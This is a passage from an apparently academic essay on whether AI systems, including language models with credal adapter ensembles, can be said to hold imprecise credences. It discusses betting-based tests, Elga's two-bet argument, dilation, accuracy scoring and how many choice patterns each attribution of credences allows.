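| Questions | Gemma, averaging | Gemma, bounds | Llama, averaging | Llama, bounds | Qwen, averaging | Qwen, bounds |
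|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 84.5 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 82.5 |
| TriviaQA with passage | 92.0 | 91.5 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA without passage | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 99.5 | 99.8 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 95.0 | 95.3 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 93.8 |

The bounds did better in ten of the fifteen comparisons, but by only one or two questions in six of those ten. The set therefore adds little beyond the average for ranking answers by reliability.

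The credal approach has more effect on when the system answers. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages in CoQA with wrong ones, the share of questions that the credal system answered on Gemma fell from 48% to 4%. With a threshold set so that it answered the same share of the original questions, the averaging system answered more of the altered questions than the credal system did on Gemma and Llama, but not on Qwen.

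The commitment rule has no adjustable threshold, but on at least 98% of questions it made the same decision as a rule that commits when the lower probability is at least 0.5. If every adapter gives an answer a probability above 0.5, each leaves less than 0.5 for everything else, so the system must commit. Its answers and refusals therefore look much like those of a system that has a sharp credence equal to the lower probability and loses as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one.

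Access to the adapters does help to separate two kinds of refusal. The Gemma system committed to an answer on 97% of harmful requests and 38% of harmless ones. Its committed answers to the harmful requests were refusals, because safety training had made the adapters agree on declining. A trained refusal can therefore come with a very narrow range, whereas the system fails to commit on a factual question when its ranges overlap.

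Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that five adapters are too few to cover all the plausible ways of tuning the model, so the ranges tend to be too narrow. When they sorted the multiple-choice questions into 30 groups by confidence, the share of right answers fell within the average range in 24 groups and below it in the other six. The adapters also share a frozen model, so they may all repeat its errors. The method takes five times as much computation to run as a single model, and the tests covered only short answers.

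### Whether wide sets go with errors

A wide range should mean that the system lacks evidence, but real data rarely show how much a prediction would have changed with more evidence. To measure this, Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data*, simulated landscapes with mineral deposits, where they knew the true probabilities. They simulated drilling the same holes again with fresh results, refitted the model 80 times, and measured how much its predictions varied from place to place.

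They then tested which measure of an ensemble's disagreement best matched this variation. With two to five members, the width of the range ranked locations slightly better than the standard measure for averaged ensembles, by 0.06 to 0.07 in rank correlation. The advantage disappeared at about ten members, and at 40 the standard measure did better. Cutting the number of drill samples from 500 to 100 did not increase the advantage. This fits poorly with the usual argument for credal sets, that they help most when evidence is scarce.

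The choice of width measure matters much more. A popular measure subtracts the lowest entropy, or unpredictability, of any function in the set from the highest. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 then scores 0.03 bits, while a range from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.41 bits, although both are 0.2 wide. In the two-class simulations, this measure's correlation with the true variation was about zero, compared with 0.52 for the simple width. For more than two classes, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, propose half the largest distance between any two functions in the set. With five members, this requires comparing only ten pairs.

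Measuring disagreement among the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error that they all share. If a survey never samples the barren granite beside an ore body, every member may extend the ore into the granite, which would make the range of predictions narrow and wrong.

Results on images are mixed. In *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), a credal classifier gave wider sets for images it got wrong than for those it got right. But when Löhr and colleagues degraded images of blood cells, the sets from earlier kinds of credal classifier barely widened as accuracy fell. The sets from their own classifier widened much more, because fewer training examples resembled the degraded images.

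### When the set belongs to the system

A set of probability functions inside a machine is a good candidate for the machine's own belief state if it guides the machine's choices, responds to evidence, and is more than the designer's record of how far to trust the model. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model use its belief-like representations covers only the first of these conditions.

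Some credal sets are plainly records. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) build theirs after training, by comparing a new case with examples set aside for checking the classifier. Each label gets a score for how well it fits, and the highest score is set to 1. Suppose the classifier picks "husky", as it would without the credal set, and the scores are 1 for "husky", 0.3 for "retriever" and 0.05 for "cat". The set then contains every probability function that gives "husky" at least 0.7 and "cat" at most 0.05.

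Such a set can also be wide when no evidence is missing. If all the set-aside examples were tosses of fair coins, a common scoring method would assign 1 to both heads and tails. The set would then include every probability of heads from 0 to 1, although a sharp credence of 0.5 would be right. Chau and colleagues therefore interpret the width as total uncertainty, including randomness.

The "credal sets" in *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann, 2025) are even further from beliefs. They enclose scores for how varied a model's stories are in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, rather than probabilities of events.

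An ordinary deep ensemble fails the requirement about choice, because only the average of its members' predictions affects what it does. It would meet that requirement if it chose an option only when every member's predictions favoured it, but the members differ partly because of their random starting weights, which are not evidence. A Bayesian neural network does better on evidence, because it updates its distribution over weights by Bayes' rule. This distribution also guides choice through the averaged prediction, so it is part of the system's belief state, but that belief state is sharp.

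The best candidate for an imprecise belief state is a simulated driver that Löhr and colleagues built on their credal method. It could take a short route through three dangerous squares, which led to a crash in about 27% of drives, or a longer safe route. It learned from a fixed record that might contain only a few visits to the dangerous squares. When the record contained no crashes, a cautious driver that used the best-fitting estimate put the chance of a crash at zero and took the short route. The driver with the credal set never took it, because it judged each route by the worst probability in its set, which still included high crash probabilities. A sharp credence that started well above zero might have led to the same choice, but we can inspect this driver and see that the set produced it. The set also narrows as observations accumulate.

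Credal Large Language Models are a harder case. The credal set determines whether they answer, and it changes in response to a misleading passage. But Manchingal and colleagues describe the adapters as a sensitivity analysis of tuning decisions that the data leave open, which sounds like a designer's record. Adding an adapter can never narrow an answer's range. In one test of Llama on the same questions, increasing the number of adapters from two to five reduced the share on which the model committed to an answer under the first-token rule from 39% to 27%.

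If the AI is the frozen model, its set mostly reflects the different ways its designers could have tuned it. An interpretationist could instead treat the adapters and the commitment rule as parts of one agent, and count the set as that agent's belief state. But so far the set has determined only whether the system answers and what it answers. The case for this reading would be stronger if the same lower and upper probabilities also explained which bets the system took and when it looked for more evidence, without its designers writing a new rule for each.

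## Whether charity favours imprecise credences

Interpretationists choose between attributions partly by a principle of charity, preferring the one that makes an agent's beliefs and choices more reasonable. If imprecise credences are never reasonable, charity counts against attributing them to an AI. But if imprecise credences are sometimes the right response to poor evidence, charity may favour attributing them to an AI that refuses bets when its evidence is poor.

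### Evidence that supports no single number

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger on the street who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. He asks how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and uses the example to introduce a view that he goes on to reject. On that view, the evidence is too unspecific to support 18%, 54% or any other single number, however much computing power is available, and a range such as 10% to 80% is a better response.

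Levi, Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley defend versions of this view. Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. Suppose you have seen a hundred tosses of one coin, about half heads, and know that it is fair. You know nothing about the bias of a second coin. The evidence is balanced in both cases, but there is much more of it for the first coin. Assigning a sharp credence of 0.5 to heads for both coins doesn't represent this difference, but assigning a range from 0 to 1 for the second coin does.

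Defenders of sharp credences reply that your credences for the two coins should respond differently to evidence. If you consider every bias of the second coin equally likely, your credence in heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3 after one head, while your credence for the fair coin should stay at 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but points out that this difference cannot justify preferring to bet on the fair coin. It also warns against using the width of a range to measure lack of evidence. The range may be wide because the evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased.

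Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, gives an argument that this reply does not address. Suppose you know only that ice stays in a certain cloud for between one and three hours. If you spread your credence evenly over that range, you give a 50% probability to the ice staying less than two hours. But you could also describe the ice by how fast it falls, which is between 1/3 and 1 cloud-depth per hour. If you spread your credence evenly over the speeds, that probability becomes 75%. No sharp credence is neutral under both descriptions, but the set of all probability functions is.

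Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, makes a related complaint about the Doomsday argument. One version starts from a single probability function meant to express ignorance of how many people will ever live, and concludes with 95% confidence that the total will be at most 20 times the number born so far. Benétreau-Dupin thinks nobody should be able to learn so much from ignorance, and replaces the single function with a set of functions.

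### Two bets and a sure gain

Elga's case against imprecise credences uses two bets, offered one after the other, each of which the agent can accept or decline. The dry bet pays 15 if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains. The rain bet pays 15 if it rains and loses 10 if it stays dry. The agent values money linearly and cares about nothing else. It knows from the start that it will be offered both bets and that its opinion about rain won't change in between. If it takes both, it gains 5 whatever the weather.

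For an agent with credence p in rain, the dry bet is worth 15 − 25p and the rain bet 25p − 10. The dry bet is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and the rain bet if p is above 0.4, so an agent with a sharp credence always takes at least one. But if the agent's credences run from 0.1 to 0.8, the dry bet is worth anything from −5 to 12.5 and the rain bet anything from −7.5 to 10. Several of the decision rules discussed earlier, including maximality and E-admissibility, let the agent decline each bet in turn. It then gets nothing, though taking both bets would have guaranteed it 5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do this, though he admits he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

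In the four-price record, the AI refused these same two bets at 1/25 of the size. Buying a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if it rains gains 0.60 if it rains and loses 0.40 if it doesn't, which matches the rain bet. Selling the ticket at 0.60 matches the dry bet. Making both trades would have earned the AI 0.20 for certain. So if the AI knew about both offers, the behaviour that looked like the best evidence of imprecise credences is what Elga considers irrational.

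### What the replies cost

Levi accepted that a rational agent may refuse both bets. He held that an agent with several permissible probability functions need not use the same one for both decisions. The drawback of this view is that it counts an agent as rational even if the agent knowingly passes up free money.

Another reply is that the agent should bet by the midpoint of its range. With credences from 0.1 to 0.8, it would act on 0.45 and take both bets. But it would then put a price of exactly 45 on a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. Elga objects that if the evidence is too poor to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too poor to support a price of exactly 45.

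The agent's range of credences might instead narrow when it acts. For example, if it declines the dry bet, its range for rain might shrink to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it would then accept the rain bet. This oddly makes beliefs depend on choices. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, although they know their clothes have no bearing on the weather.

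A subtler proposal evaluates the agent's choices together, without changing its beliefs. Declining either bet may be reasonable, but declining both is not, so an agent that has declined the dry bet should plan to take the rain bet. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. On one occasion she has already declined the dry bet, and on another she is offered only the rain bet. The rain bet has the same possible results for her both times, so it is hard to see why she should have to take it only on the first occasion.

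In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument fails against Γ-maximin. Suppose an agent follows this rule, knows that it does, and looks ahead. If it has taken the dry bet, taking the rain bet too guarantees 5, while stopping there could be worth −5, so it will take the rain bet. If it has declined the dry bet, the rain bet could be worth −7.5, so it will decline that too. Its first decision is therefore between a certain 5 and nothing, and it takes both bets. However, an agent following Γ-maximin will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

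Chandler proves that Γ-maximin never permits refusing both bets, whatever the agent's range, if the agent knows that the second offer is coming, is certain that it will choose rationally and keep the same credences, and remembers what it chose. Even under these conditions, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance permit refusing both.

In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) doubts that agents with imprecise credences can look ahead in this way. She thinks such credences typically show up as unstable betting at prices inside the agent's range. Suppose a bookmaker takes your bets on rain, loses the slips and offers you the same bets again five minutes later. At a price of 0.50, you might accept the first time and decline the second, although nothing relevant has changed. If your choices are this arbitrary, you cannot predict how you will respond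 to the rain bet, and the argument that saves Γ-maximin fails.

But Mahtani also finds Elga's conclusion hard to accept. Nearly everyone bets unstably on questions like whether it will rain in London on a distant date. If rationality requires stable bets based on sharp credences, then nearly everyone is irrational in the ordinary sense of the word. A charitable interpreter should be reluctant to adopt a standard with this result.

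### Learning that widens credences

Imprecise credences can also respond strangely to evidence. In a puzzle from the philosopher Roger White, someone who knows whether a claim X is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. They then write whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Suppose an AI knows this procedure, and its credences in X run from 0.1 to 0.9. The coin is tossed and lands with "X" facing up. How confident should the AI be that it landed heads?

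Before seeing the coin, its credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now it knows that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. For a function in the set that gives X the probability x, the new probability of heads is

0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x.

So the AI's credences in heads now run from 0.1 to 0.9. If "not X" had been facing up, the new probability would have been 1 − x, and the range would have been the same. This widening is called dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied its mathematics in 1993.

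White objects that the AI knows in advance what its range will be, whichever side it sees, so it should already have that range. This objection appeals to the Reflection Principle, which roughly says that your present credence should match the credence you expect to have in the future.

Joyce's reply depends on treating the belief state as a set of functions instead of an interval. A function that gives X a probability of 0.9 will give heads 0.9 if "X" is showing and 0.1 if "not X" is. These average 0.5, so the function satisfies Reflection, and so does every other function in the set. The two possible sets of new opinions differ, though they cover the same range. The side that shows is also relevant to heads on every function except the one that gives X exactly 0.5. But Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account combined with Reflection can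 lead to inconsistent beliefs. In Topey's view, defenders of imprecise credences must find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the credences in White's case should be sharp.

Even if Joyce is right, dilation can lead an agent to avoid free information. Suppose the AI follows Γ-maximin and can pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, the AI expects to gain 0.05 from buying the ticket. After looking, its expected gain could be as low as −0.35, so it would decline. It would therefore pay up to 0.05 not to look.

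This odd behaviour would be useful to an interpreter. An experimenter could copy a conversation before the coin appears, show "X" in one copy and "not X" in the other, and offer the heads ticket at 0.45 in both. If the AI has a sharp credence in X, its credence in heads will be at least 0.5 in one of the copies, so it should buy the ticket in that copy. If it buys before seeing the coin but declines in both copies afterwards, neither a fixed cost of trading nor a dislike of gambling would explain the change. The AI might still have misunderstood a complicated puzzle, so the experimenter should check that it can work out the answer when told the probability of X.

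### Ranges that never narrow

Rinard's marbles, described earlier, illustrate the problem of belief inertia: credences that range from 0 to 1 will still do so after any amount of ordinary evidence. Walley did not find this troubling, because he regarded complete ignorance as a trivial model of belief from which we should not expect much. A slightly narrower range can shift quickly. Credences from 0.01 to 0.99 would move to between 0.5 and 0.9999 after evidence that multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 99, and a second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the lower end to 0.99. But it is hard to justify starting at 0.01 rather than 0.001, which would have risen to only about 0.91 after both pieces of evidence. Another proposal, mentioned in the encyclopedia, is to drop functions from the set if they gave the evidence too low a probability, but nobody has fully worked out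 the details.

### Whether imprecise credences can be accurate

Credences are supposed to be accurate as well as useful for betting, and the impossibility results on scoring probability ranges suggest that imprecise credences have no advantage in accuracy. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield gave a simple version of these results in 2017. Under the Brier score, for example, a sharp credence q in rain has a loss of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Suppose some way of scoring ranges gives an imprecise credence a loss of a if it rains and b if it stays dry.

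If √a + √b is at least 1, some sharp credence between 1 − √a and √b does at least as well as the range in any weather. The earlier example, in which a sharp 0.45 scored better than the range from 0.3 to 0.6, is one such case.

If √a + √b is less than 1, the imprecise credence scores better than some sharp credence q whether or not it rains. It would then be more accurate than q even for someone who knew the chance of rain was exactly q. So a score of this kind either gives imprecise credences no advantage over sharp ones or penalises sharp credences when they are clearly right.

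One response is to deny that accuracy is all that makes credences rational. Joyce cannot easily say this, because Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler found a conflict between his views. The philosopher Ben Levinstein suggests that the problem arises only for credences that are determinately imprecise. If it is indeterminate which sharp credence an agent has, each candidate has an ordinary Brier score, and the agent's accuracy is merely indeterminate. But if trading were free, every candidate would make at least one refusal in the four-price record a mistake, as with the vague credences discussed earlier.

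### Which reading is more charitable

These objections show that an interpreter cannot attribute imprecise credences to an AI simply because they excuse its refusals, though none proves that such credences are always irrational. The table compares four readings of the AI's refusals to buy at 0.40 and to sell at 0.60 in the four-price record.

| Reading | Which refusals are mistakes |
|---|---|
| Sharp credence of 0.5, free trading | Both, each passing up an expected 0.10 |
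| Sharp credence of 0.35, free trading | Declining to sell at 0.60, which passes up 0.25 |
| Sharp credence of 0.5, each trade costs 0.15 | Neither |
| Credences from 0.35 to 0.65, Bewley's rule | Neither on its own, but perhaps the pair |

The cost of trading makes all of the AI's behaviour reasonable. It even meets Elga's objection, because making both trades would cost 0.30 and bring in only 0.20. Charity alone would therefore favour attributing a sharp credence and a trading cost to the AI, unless there is independent evidence that it has no such cost. The wheel-ticket test described earlier can supply that evidence.

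If the AI reliably declines both sides of bets on rain but trades correctly on the wheel, the imprecise reading makes more of its behaviour reasonable than a reading on which it has a sharp credence and makes mistakes about rain. Charity allows for mistakes, and one with an ordinary explanation, such as a slip in a long calculation, does little to make an agent unreasonable. But slips should sometimes lead the AI to make bad trades as well as to miss good ones, and an AI that reliably declines does not show that pattern.

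The imprecise reading becomes more plausible if the AI refuses fewer bets as it gets more evidence. Suppose it trades at more prices after seeing the weather on a hundred similar days than after seeing ten. Imprecise credences make both the early refusals and the later trades reasonable, while a general tendency to err does not explain the change. But an AI with sharp credences could also reasonably behave this way if it suspects that whoever offers the bet knows more than it does, and worries less about this as it gathers evidence. To check this, the experimenter can tell the AI that a random device picks the price and side of each bet.

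### Separate conversations

Refusing both trades is a mistake only if the AI was in a position to take them together. Elga's agent knows about both offers in advance. A language model that gets each offer in a separate conversation usually knows about only one of them, so it doesn't meet Chandler's conditions. Mahtani likewise notes that someone who objects to irrational sequences need not count every series of choices as a sequence. They might require the agent to expect the later choices or to see them all as parts of one larger action.

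Two conversations with the same model do not meet this requirement just because they use the same weights. Making each offer in a separate copy of one conversation, as advised earlier, therefore has another advantage, because Elga's criticism does not apply to refusals in different copies. For a record of such refusals, once the wheel ticket and the random device have ruled out costs and suspicion, charity favours imprecise credences over a sharp credence with errors.

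Things change if the AI carries memory between conversations, or if it gets both offers in one conversation and is told about them at the start. With credences from 0.35 to 0.65, an AI that follows Γ-maximin and looks ahead should now buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60 for a certain gain of 0.20. An AI that follows Bewley's rule would still refuse if it treats its current holdings as the status quo at each step. If an AI refuses both trades even after working out that together they guarantee a profit, the imprecise reading no longer makes it clearly more reasonable than the sharp reading with errors does.

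Language models allow an intermediate case, in which the experimenter tells two copies about each other's offers but lets neither see the other's answer. Suppose both copies care about their combined winnings and follow Γ-maximin. Each should then make the same choice it expects the other to make, whether that is to trade or to refuse. If each has good reason to expect the other to refuse, neither makes a mistake by refusing, even though together they miss a guaranteed gain.

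## Whether a set of probabilities can fit any behaviour

An AI's refusals can be evidence that it has imprecise credences only if some other behaviour would have been evidence that it doesn't. The triviality objection is that no behaviour would be, because a wide enough set of probabilities fits almost anything an AI might do.

### The objection

Suppose an AI must pick one option from every menu, and an interpreter attributes to it the set of all probability functions and a decision rule called maximality. Maximality excludes an option only if a single rival has higher expected utility on every function in the set. For each state of the world, the set includes a function that assigns that state probability 1. On that function, an option's expected utility is its utility in that state, so a rival can have higher expected utility on every function only if it has higher utility in every state.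 The interpreter can therefore accommodate any pick unless another option on the menu has higher utility in every state.

For example, an AI might buy the rain ticket for 0.90 in one conversation and sell it for 0.10 in the next. Buying at 0.90 is better than selling at that price if it rains, and selling at 0.10 is better than buying at that price if it stays dry. Both choices therefore fit the widest set of probabilities, although together they lose 0.80 whether or not it rains.

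Sharp credences face the same objection if the interpreter may choose any utility function. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that every option maximises expected utility for some probability function and utility function. For an agent that cared about nothing, for example, every option would do so. Yamin and colleagues block another trivial explanation, which assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. They let utility depend only on the action and the true state, not on the information the agent has.

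Interpreters who attribute sharp credences accept such limits on utility. Those who attribute sets need limits on the set, the decision rule or both.

### Counting the patterns

We can measure how permissive an attribution is by counting the patterns of choice it allows. Suppose an AI must either buy or sell the rain ticket at each of nine prices, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns.

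An AI with a sharp credence buys at every price below its credence and sells at every price above it. Its pattern of choices depends only on how many of the nine prices are below its credence. That number ranges from 0 to 9, so sharp credences allow 10 patterns, ignoring credences that exactly equal a price. With the widest set and maximality, buying and selling are both permissible at every price, so all 512 patterns fit.

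If the AI may also decline, there are three possible answers at each of the nine prices, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns. A sharp credence still allows only 10. Under Bewley's rule, an AI buys at prices below its range of credences, declines at prices inside the range and sells at prices above it. The number of prices at which it buys and the number at which it sells determine the pattern, and they add up to at most 9. If it never buys, it can sell at anything from 0 to 9 prices, which gives 10 patterns. If it buys at one price, there are 9 patterns, and so on down to a single pattern if it buys at all nine. Bewley's rule therefore allows 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 patterns.

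| Attribution | Patterns allowed if the AI must buy or sell | Patterns allowed if it may also decline |
|---|---|---|
| Any sharp credence | 10 of 512 | 10 of 19,683 |
| Any interval, Γ-maximin | 10 of 512 | 55 of 19,683 |
| Any interval, Bewley's rule | No status quo to apply it to | 55 of 19,683 |
| Any interval, maximality | 512 of 512 | 19,683 of 19,683 |

Under Γ-maximin, an AI that must trade buys whenever the price is below the midpoint of its range. This makes the rule as restrictive as a sharp credence in forced choice, but it also means that nobody could tell the two apart from these answers.

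So the objection fails against Bewley's rule when the AI can decline. It succeeds against maximality if the range is unlimited, but fails if the interpreter limits the range in advance. Suppose the interval may cover at most three of the nine prices. A forced-choice record then fits only if any purchases and sales that are out of order fall within three neighbouring prices. Of the 512 possible patterns, 32 fit. Among these, 10 have nothing out of order, 8 have two neighbouring answers the wrong way round, and 14 have disorder that spans three prices.

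### What the rules exclude

Some behaviour looks too incoherent for any set of probabilities to explain. An AI might pay a small fee to swap ticket A for ticket B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It might accept bets that together lose money whatever happens, or buy a ticket at a high price after refusing the same ticket at a lower one. It might also violate independence, for example by paying to swap a rain ticket for a ticket on a fair coin and also paying to swap a no-rain ticket for the same coin ticket.

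Bewley's rule excludes all four behaviours, however wide the set is. For example, if every function favours each of the three swaps, each must rank A minus three fees above A, which is impossible. Maximality excludes none of the four if the set is wide enough and the AI makes each choice separately, but it excludes all of them if the AI chooses a complete plan from a single menu.

| Behaviour | Bewley's rule | Γ-maximin | Maximality, separate choices | Maximality, one plan |
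|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to swap A for B, B for C and C for A | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Buying a rain ticket and a no-rain ticket for 0.60 each | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Buying at 0.60 but refusing to buy at 0.40 | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Paying to swap either weather ticket for the coin ticket | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |

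An experimenter can turn the last row into a single plan by tossing a second coin to decide which weather ticket the AI receives. If the AI plans to keep whichever ticket it gets, it has an even chance of winning the prize in any weather. If it plans to pay for the swap, it has the same chance but loses the fee.

Suppose the AI submits all nine answers in the nine-price test together, as a single plan, and cares only about its total winnings. Among the plans that buy a given number of tickets and sell the rest, the one that buys at the lowest prices pays more than the others in every state. Maximality therefore leaves one plan for each number of purchases from 0 to 9, and these are the same 10 patterns that a sharp credence allows. If the AI may also decline, maximality leaves 19 plans, none of which declines at more than one price. Asking for a plan thus stops the widest set from allowing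 too many patterns, but it also rules out most of the refusals that would distinguish imprecise credences from sharp ones.

Language models show some of this behaviour. According to Andrews, Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences left language models open to Dutch books and money pumps, which are series of trades that extract money from an agent. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial inconsistencies between logically related forecasts, even when models reasoned at length.

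Under Bewley's rule, exploitable trades of this kind count against imprecise credences as much as against sharp ones. An interpreter could reply that the models have very wide ranges of probabilities and pick arbitrarily from them each time. This would fit the data, but it would have fit almost any other answers equally well.

### Rewarding fit and penalising permissiveness

Economists have long faced this problem when they test whether shoppers' purchases fit some utility function. As *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* puts it, success might be a triumph for the theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". The paper separates the two possibilities with a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten. Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, studies the measure

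success = share of records that fit − share of possible patterns allowed.

A theory that allows every pattern of answers fits every record, so it scores 100% − 100% = 0. Any theory would also score zero on average if the AI answered at random, with every pattern equally likely, because the expected share of records that fit would equal the share of patterns the theory allows.

Suppose an AI faces the forced nine-price test for 200 events. Of the 200 records, 120 fit a sharp credence, another 30 fit an interval that covers at most three prices, and 50 fit only wider intervals.

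| Attribution | Records that fit | Patterns allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp credence | 60% | 1.95% | 58.05% |
| Interval covering at most three prices, maximality | 75% | 6.25% | 68.75% |
| Any interval, maximality | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The limited intervals score best here because they fit 15 percentage points more of the records than sharp credences do, and allow only about 4 points more of the patterns. If they had fitted only five more records than sharp credences did, they would have scored lower. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal make the same point about theories that predict a set of outcomes. A larger set is more likely to include the actual outcome, so they judge a theory by its precision as well as its errors.

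The measure treats every pattern as equally surprising, which is a serious weakness for tests of AI systems. An AI with a policy against gambling would decline to bet at all nine prices for every event. These records would all fit Bewley's rule with credences from 0 to 1, and the attribution would score 100% minus 55/19,683, or 99.7%. But the refusals might have nothing to do with credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from the philosopher Jon Williamson that someone may refuse all bets except at extremely favourable odds, and that such behaviour does not reveal their credences.

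The measure also cannot distinguish imprecise credences from a sharp credence with a trading cost that may differ between events. As explained earlier, the two lead to the same refusals, so they allow the same 55 patterns and always receive the same score.

The wheel-ticket test can distinguish imprecise credences from a sharp credence with a cost of trading. Suppose the AI buys a wheel ticket with a stated 55% chance of winning at every price up to 0.5 and sells it at every price from 0.6. Its cost of trading must then be less than 0.05, so a sharp credence could explain a refusal to trade the rain ticket at no more than one of the nine prices. A sharp credence with a cost therefore fits only 19 of the 55 patterns that imprecise credences allow.

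### Summaries and causes

An attribution of imprecise credences might explain nothing even if it fits an AI's choices well and allows few other patterns of choice. Suppose we define an AI's representor as the set of probabilities that fits its choices under Bewley's rule. Then saying that the AI declined a bet because its credences were imprecise would only restate that it declines bets of this kind.

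Meacham and Weisberg object to reading sharp credences off Savage's theorem. They write that a bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now believes that a certain act will endanger Irene Adler and wants to endanger her, yet still prefers to keep her safe. The theorem would assign him his old beliefs and desires, because it uses only his preferences. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that such a theorem gives no indication that its probability function matches the agent's degrees of belief.

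Meacham and Weisberg pose a dilemma about what connects the function in the theorem to the agent's beliefs. If the connection is an empirical claim, it needs evidence, and the evidence from people is poor, because they often violate the axioms and other theories predict their choices better. If the connection is a definition, nobody can dispute it, but we have no reason to think that the newly defined "credences" are what we wanted to know about.

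Meacham and Weisberg discuss a different answer from the philosopher Lyle Zynda. He regards two representations that yield the same preferences as two notations for the same state of mind, so only what all such representations share is real. On his view, the agent's ranking of A as more likely than B is real, but a numerical difference between them, such as 0.5, is only part of the notation.

A function that Meacham and Weisberg use shows how different the notations can be. It replaces each probability p below 1 with q = 1/(1 − p) − 2, so credences from 0.3 to 0.6 become numbers from about −0.57 to 0.5. These aren't probabilities, but an AI that values the ticket at 1 − 1/(q + 2) will make exactly the same trades. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* builds on Zynda's example and examines when two such representations describe different psychologies and when they describe the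 same one in different ways.

Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda gives up too much by denying that differences in confidence have sizes. Someone can choose immediately between a bet that 2 + 2 = 4 and a bet with the same prize that George W. Bush is an alien. They would take longer to choose between a bet that Bush is an alien and a bet that Dick Cheney is. The first choice seems to be faster because the difference in confidence is larger.

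For sets of probabilities, Zynda's view would make the 0.3 width of a range from 0.3 to 0.6 an artefact of the notation, but the preferences behind it would remain. An AI with that range of credences prefers the rain ticket to any wheel ticket with a chance below 30%, prefers any wheel ticket with a chance above 60% to the rain ticket, and doesn't rank the rain ticket against wheel tickets with chances in between. Every notation has to preserve these facts about the AI's preferences.

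The AI's trades don't show why it has these preferences, since a table of stored answers could produce the same trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise between treating credences as summaries of dispositions and treating them as quantities in the head. On this view, a degree of belief is whatever psychological factor plays the role of belief in choice, assertion, reasoning and inference. A representor would then explain an AI's refusals if one state inside the AI produced them and also shaped what it said about rain, how it revised its view and when it looked for a forecast. The table would fail this test because its trades would stay the same after a new forecast.

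### Whether the set adds predictions

Meacham and Weisberg also consider the weaker claim that a theorem's probabilities and utilities approximate a person's beliefs and desires. They reply that this claim is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes the behaviour better. For an AI with apparent gaps in its preferences, the main alternatives to a set of probabilities are a sharp credence with noise and a mixture of sharp credences.

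Ajayi and colleagues apply a similar standard to the utilities that researchers attribute to language models. They note that philosophers often regard such representations as easy to construct, and they think the real test is whether the preferences generalise to new cases. In one of their tests, they fit utilities to 80% of the pairs of options and check the predictions on the other 20%.

The best argument for a representor is that two numbers fitted to one set of trades predict quite different trades. Suppose an AI buys the rain ticket at prices below 0.3, sells it above 0.6 and declines to trade in between. It then learns something that is nine times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, its lower probability should rise from 0.3 to 0.79 and its upper probability from 0.6 to 0.93. The table compares this prediction with the predictions of three rivals that start from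 similar numbers.

| Attribution before the evidence | Buys after the evidence | Sells after the evidence | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credences from 0.3 to 0.6, Bewley's rule | Below 0.79 | Above 0.93 | In between |
| Sharp credence of 0.45, cost of 0.15 per trade | Below 0.73 | At no price below 1 | At all other prices |
| Sharp credence of 0.45 with noise | Mostly below 0.88 | Mostly above 0.88 | Rarely |
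| Mixture of credences 0.3 and 0.6 | Below 0.79, and in some conversations up to 0.93 | Above 0.93, and in some conversations from 0.79 | Never |

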